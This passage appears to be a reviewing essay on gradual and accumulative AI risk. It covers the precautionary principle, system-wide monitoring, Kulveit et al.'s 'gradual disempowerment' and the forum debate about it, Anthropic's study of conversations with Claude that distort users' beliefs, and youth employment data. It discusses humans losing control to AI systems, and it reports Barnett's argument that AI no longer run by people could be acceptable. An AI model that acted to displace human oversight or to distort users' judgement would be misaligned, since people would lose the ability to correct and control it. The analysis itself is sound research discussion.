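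Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to challenge this account in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). A technical plateau would protect people from a superintelligent system, but it might not remove accumulative risk. That risk comes from how widely organisations use AI and how closely their systems depend on each other, so less powerful AI could still create it.

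Vredenburgh also doubts that an accident would always come in time to prompt a ban. In her example, banks kept less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system still absorbed shocks and nothing prompted stricter rules. Once reserves fell far enough, the system could no longer absorb shocks. If AI weakens society in the same way, the first accident bad enough to change people's minds might also cause the collapse.

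Under the precautionary principle, very roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that it may not help here, because each decision to use another AI system adds little risk and may bring large benefits. The risk looks unacceptable only when someone considers all the decisions together, and the principle doesn't specify whether to do that.

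In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say their account can include accumulative risk because it covers long periods. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, they were powerful enough to cause extinction, so humanity had never reached a technical plateau. This makes the account consistent but makes a plateau much less useful as a sign of safety, because people might have to wait centuries to find out whether they had reached one.

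They agree with Vredenburgh that politicians would find the precautionary principle hard to apply, but they still think that, ideally, it would require a ban at some point. Each year of development makes society more dependent on AI and makes a later reversal harder, and decision-makers should count that future risk as well. Eventually the total risk would exceed what the principle allows, even if nobody could tell exactly when.

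The difficulty of telling when a society will become vulnerable matters a great deal in practice. In the worked example, resilience after five years is 85 if repair is steady and 83 if it is weakening. A real measurement could easily miss that difference, yet the society with weakening repair becomes vulnerable four years earlier. Cappelen and colleagues do not answer Vredenburgh's point that an accident may come too late.

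### Monitoring the whole system

Kasirzadeh attributes part of the difficulty to what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Some frameworks cover social and ethical risks, and others cover catastrophic or existential ones, each with its own terms and methods. She cites Anthropic's first safety policy as a framework for catastrophic risks that operates separately from work on social harms. Risks can build up unnoticed in the gaps between frameworks, and incident trackers that rate one event at a time won't reveal them.

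Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies, each monitoring one sector and sharing data with the rest. They would look for signs that the combined damage was approaching a dangerous level, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole financial system. To deal with decisive risk, she would keep the most advanced AI under central control, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons.

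The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is one such monitor. It looks for threats to the UK financial system and reports on them twice a year. Some findings in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, resemble the stages Kasirzadeh had described long before, though the report did not test her hypothesis.

The Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it was deepening connections across the global financial system, so stress in one area was more likely to spread. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Meanwhile, higher costs and interest rates were leaving some households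 less able to cope, and rising public debt was reducing governments' ability to respond to future shocks. The Bank concluded that several weaknesses were more likely to cause trouble at the same time, which tests on AI models would not have revealed.

The similarity has limits. AI is only one source of the strain, and the Bank also blamed the conflict in the Middle East for higher energy prices and interest rates. It found that the UK financial system had been resilient and that stress had not spread far between markets. Pressure on French government bonds, for example, had little effect on British ones. Even a severe financial crisis would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

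Financial regulators have an easier job than most of Kasirzadeh's monitors would. They can measure debts and reserves in money and run stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable other social systems are to AI. But public trust has no agreed unit, and linked monitors would have to weigh a loss of trust against a loss of bank capital. They could also fail to detect people losing influence over a society that remains stable.

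## Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, humanity could slowly and irreversibly lose influence over all three. A country's banks could stay solvent and its power grids could keep running while its people lost their say over where it was heading. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, this process needs no trigger or collapse. It also doesn't need a power-seeking AI. David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, had earlier opposed dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse.

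The argument starts from the view that economies, cultures and states now broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions can't run without human work and thought. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this protection because no society has ever had to do without it.

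AI that could do the same work would remove the protection. It would also weaken deliberate control, because someone with no income can't withhold purchases. Where institutions already reward behaviour that harms people, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Damage would also spread between institutions. For example, companies that profit from automation could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion in its favour. Eventually, people might be unable to get even what they need to stay alive. The conference version, *Position* (2025), calls the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe.

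Competition would make it hard for people who saw this coming to opt out. Firms face this pressure in Critch and Russell's production web, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that others would face it too. If they opted out, governments could fall behind other countries, and artists and broadcasters could lose their audiences.

### Wages, ideas and soldiers

In the 2024 data that Kulveit and colleagues use, workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The two figures overlap because wages pay for much of the spending. Companies mostly make things people want because people have the money to buy them. If AI did most of the work, that money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have more reason to serve other companies. The economy could grow quickly while producing a smaller share of its goods for people.

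In culture, people are protected because ideas need human hosts. A religion that told its followers to stop eating would soon die out along with them. Harmful ideas do spread, but the worst tend to destroy the groups that hold them. AI systems can now write, share and respond to ideas themselves, so an idea that was disastrous for people could keep spreading after it had harmed them. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, disagrees with much of the paper, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls this a great point.

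He still expects people to control culture through demand, because they would have the money and would prefer content that was good for them. Kulveit replied that this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but influence political debate in much richer countries. Another participant in the discussion thought people could compete even if others outspent them 99 to 1, since a small budget might be enough to make content as engaging as any other. That seems plausible for a single film or post, but less clear for a lifetime of conversations with AI companions, where the company running the companion decides what it encourages.

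States need citizens to pay taxes, work in government and fight. This limits what rulers can do, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd and officials may refuse to carry out an order. A government with AI soldiers and officials would not face these refusals, and one funded by taxes on AI companies would not need its citizens to be prosperous.

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of three such states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. This is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. They are better evidence that people can live fairly well and have little say in government. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found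 oil, suggests that strong institutions can survive oil money if they come first. But Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it is only a partial test.

### Moving the problem to the state

The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI companies and give people the money. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. AI then takes over most jobs, so workers' income falls to 10 and owners' income rises to 90. If the government taxes owners 50 and gives it to workers, the workers have 60 again and can buy what they bought before.

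Their position has changed, though. Employers used to pay the whole 60 because they needed the work, whichever party was in power. Now 50 of it comes from the government, which could choose to stop paying. The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, as an oil state does from oil, so it has more reason to listen to them. People can vote to protect the payments, but if AI produces most of what they read and watch, a culture they no longer control shapes how they vote. Each remedy makes people rely more on another institution that AI is also changing.

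Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since governments have always had to enforce property rights. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker can still earn a living after losing her savings, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

This doesn't make redistribution a mistake, and Kulveit and colleagues include taxes on AI revenue among their remedies. But *Position* proposes that governments pass an AI tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, and the tax itself would make governments more dependent on AI for revenue. To protect people's influence, a country would probably have to make the payments hard for the government to take away, for instance by guaranteeing them in a constitution or paying them from a fund that citizens own directly.

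Davidson also raised the harder problem that economies, cultures and states might keep each other healthy if they reinforce each other and all three serve people reasonably well today. Mutual reinforcement alone doesn't determine whether they come to serve people better or worse. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires the pressure to automate to be stronger than people's efforts to resist it. They give reasons to expect this but don't estimate the strength of either.

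### Less powerful or worse off

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich or get richer, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions. In the absolute case, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because automated companies outbid them for land and energy.

A made-up example shows how one could turn into the other. People own 99% of all wealth, and it grows by 3% a year. AI systems own the remaining 1%, which grows by 10% a year because they invest better. After 70 years, people are almost eight times richer but own half of all wealth. After 140 years, they are more than 60 times richer and own 1%. Whether they are comfortable then depends on prices. If food and housing have become cheap, they live very well. If the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, they can afford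 about a hundredth of the land they once could.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kulveit (2025) posted a summary of the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that relative disempowerment might be good. Aristocrats lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but they didn't all become poorer, and most other people gained. Similarly, people and AI systems with different goals could both benefit from trade. Barnett added that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, so a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth having even if people no longer ran it.

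Ian Turner asked what people would have left to sell once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retirees do now. He said the law would protect their property, just as it now protects each person from everyone else, who together are far stronger. Turner doubted that laws would restrain AI systems much more capable than the people who wrote the laws, and compared this to chimpanzees trying to legislate people out of their habitat. He also expected AI systems to earn better returns than people and eventually own all the capital.

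The retirees are a weak comparison, because the workers they depend on expect to grow old too and so have their own reasons to keep pensions safe. Turner's argument about returns also has a gap, because it assumes that AI systems own what they earn. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to give them that ownership, since an owner could let an AI system invest her money unsupervised and still keep all the profit. Wealth might then become extremely concentrated, but people would still hold it.

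Kulveit replied that owning something on paper may give the owner little control. British tax officials collect money in the King's name, though he no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew this. The history shows that a formal owner can lose control, but it is poor evidence that this happens without anyone noticing.

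### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of the scenario depend on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest. He thinks handing decisions to AI systems could be very good if they did what people wanted, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

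Kulveit asked who the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is on its way to dictatorship. Davidson wondered why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's stated purposes, such as protecting its people. He also thought the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would probably notice that they were losing control.

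Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly about how institutions work today. Davidson pictures a few dozen people controlling the leading states and AI companies. Kulveit thinks leaders mostly serve the institutions they head, and keep their positions because they do. If he is right, a chief executive who wanted to slow down automation might lose her job.

Other readers questioned whether people have much control to lose. One noted that even a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off, and that companies were ignoring laws long before AI. This weakens the contrast with a present in which institutions serve people. But even a small influence can matter. Another reader observed that even very bad governments have mostly avoided killing or starving a large part of their population, and they have needed that population to work.

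Davidson also thinks people could deal with the problems as they appeared. A coup or a takeover by AI might leave no time to respond, but a gradual process would give people years to study it with AI's help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful and warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. Both could be true of different losses, since voters would notice mass unemployment but few would notice that legislators had stopped reading the bills that AI drafted for them.

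Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He had spent a couple of days on the question and called his notes very rough. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a less likely risk can still deserve attention, and that competition might keep companies from using safer AI if it cost more. Davidson's estimate covers only cases where nobody keeps power. He finds it much more plausible that most people would lose their influence while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs. That would be a disaster for nearly everyone, and a list of AI threats built around coups would miss it if nobody set out to seize power.

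### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people with trustworthy AI would ask it where things were heading. If it told them that a way of running a company or a country would leave them powerless, they would choose another. They wouldn't need to cooperate, because each shareholder or minister would have a selfish reason to keep power.

Krueger answered with a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other tells its AI to do the same but to keep the people in charge. Krueger expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, an assumption the model depends on. In a war, the slower side may well be destroyed, but in most markets a somewhat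 less efficient company can carry on for years, and a government can protect it.

Kulveit worried instead that an honest warning might not help. An AI adviser might tell someone that only a drastic reform of government would preserve human influence, then refuse to help because its overseers considered the plan a threat to the state. Companies and states would also have their own advisers, with far more computing power. A person who sues a large company today faces lawyers who are better paid but still human, so she can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to an expensive corporate one. He still supports giving people AI representatives, as the paper recommends, but thinks people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

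### What researchers have measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI affects people's judgement. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which The Decoder dates to one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgements, or produce actions that didn't fit the user's values.

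Severe cases were rare. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs (roughly 1,150 conversations in the sample), and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions (roughly 250). Some users asked Claude to write all their messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

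In a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The mix of users who leave ratings may have changed, so Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This counts against the hope that people will object as soon as AI weakens their judgement, though some may want to defer to it.

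Such reliance is different from a collective loss of influence. Someone who lets Claude write her love letters still votes, pays taxes and does work that an employer needs. Everyone could also understand the world correctly and act on their own values, yet have no effect on an economy that ran without them. Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between the two problems. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI shapes what the teams produce, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

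Employment data bear more directly on Kulveit's mechanism because they show whether employers still need people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Relative to the less exposed occupations, that is a fall of 19%, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable relative decline.

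Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assisted workers. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they have not shown AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps.

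French evidence is similarly uncertain. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, but says studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. So employers in both countries still depend heavily on human work. The US figures fit the first stage of Kulveit's story, but they would also fit if AI changed which jobs young people start in and had little further effect.

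Kulveit and colleagues proposed more direct measures of human influence, including AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), how much AI systems spend without supervision, what share of popular content people make, and how complicated laws have become. Researchers now collect some related figures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, plans to update its employment results monthly. Anthropic (2026) tracks how people use Claude across the economy, and in April it began surveying users about their work. In the spring, it also let three outside institutions run their own studies on its usage data, so the company no longer chooses all the research questions.

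These projects record who has a job and what people ask one company's AI to do, but not what AI systems spend without human approval or how often officials reject an AI system's advice. The spending might be the easiest to record first, because companies already have to account for their purchases and could note which ones no person approved.
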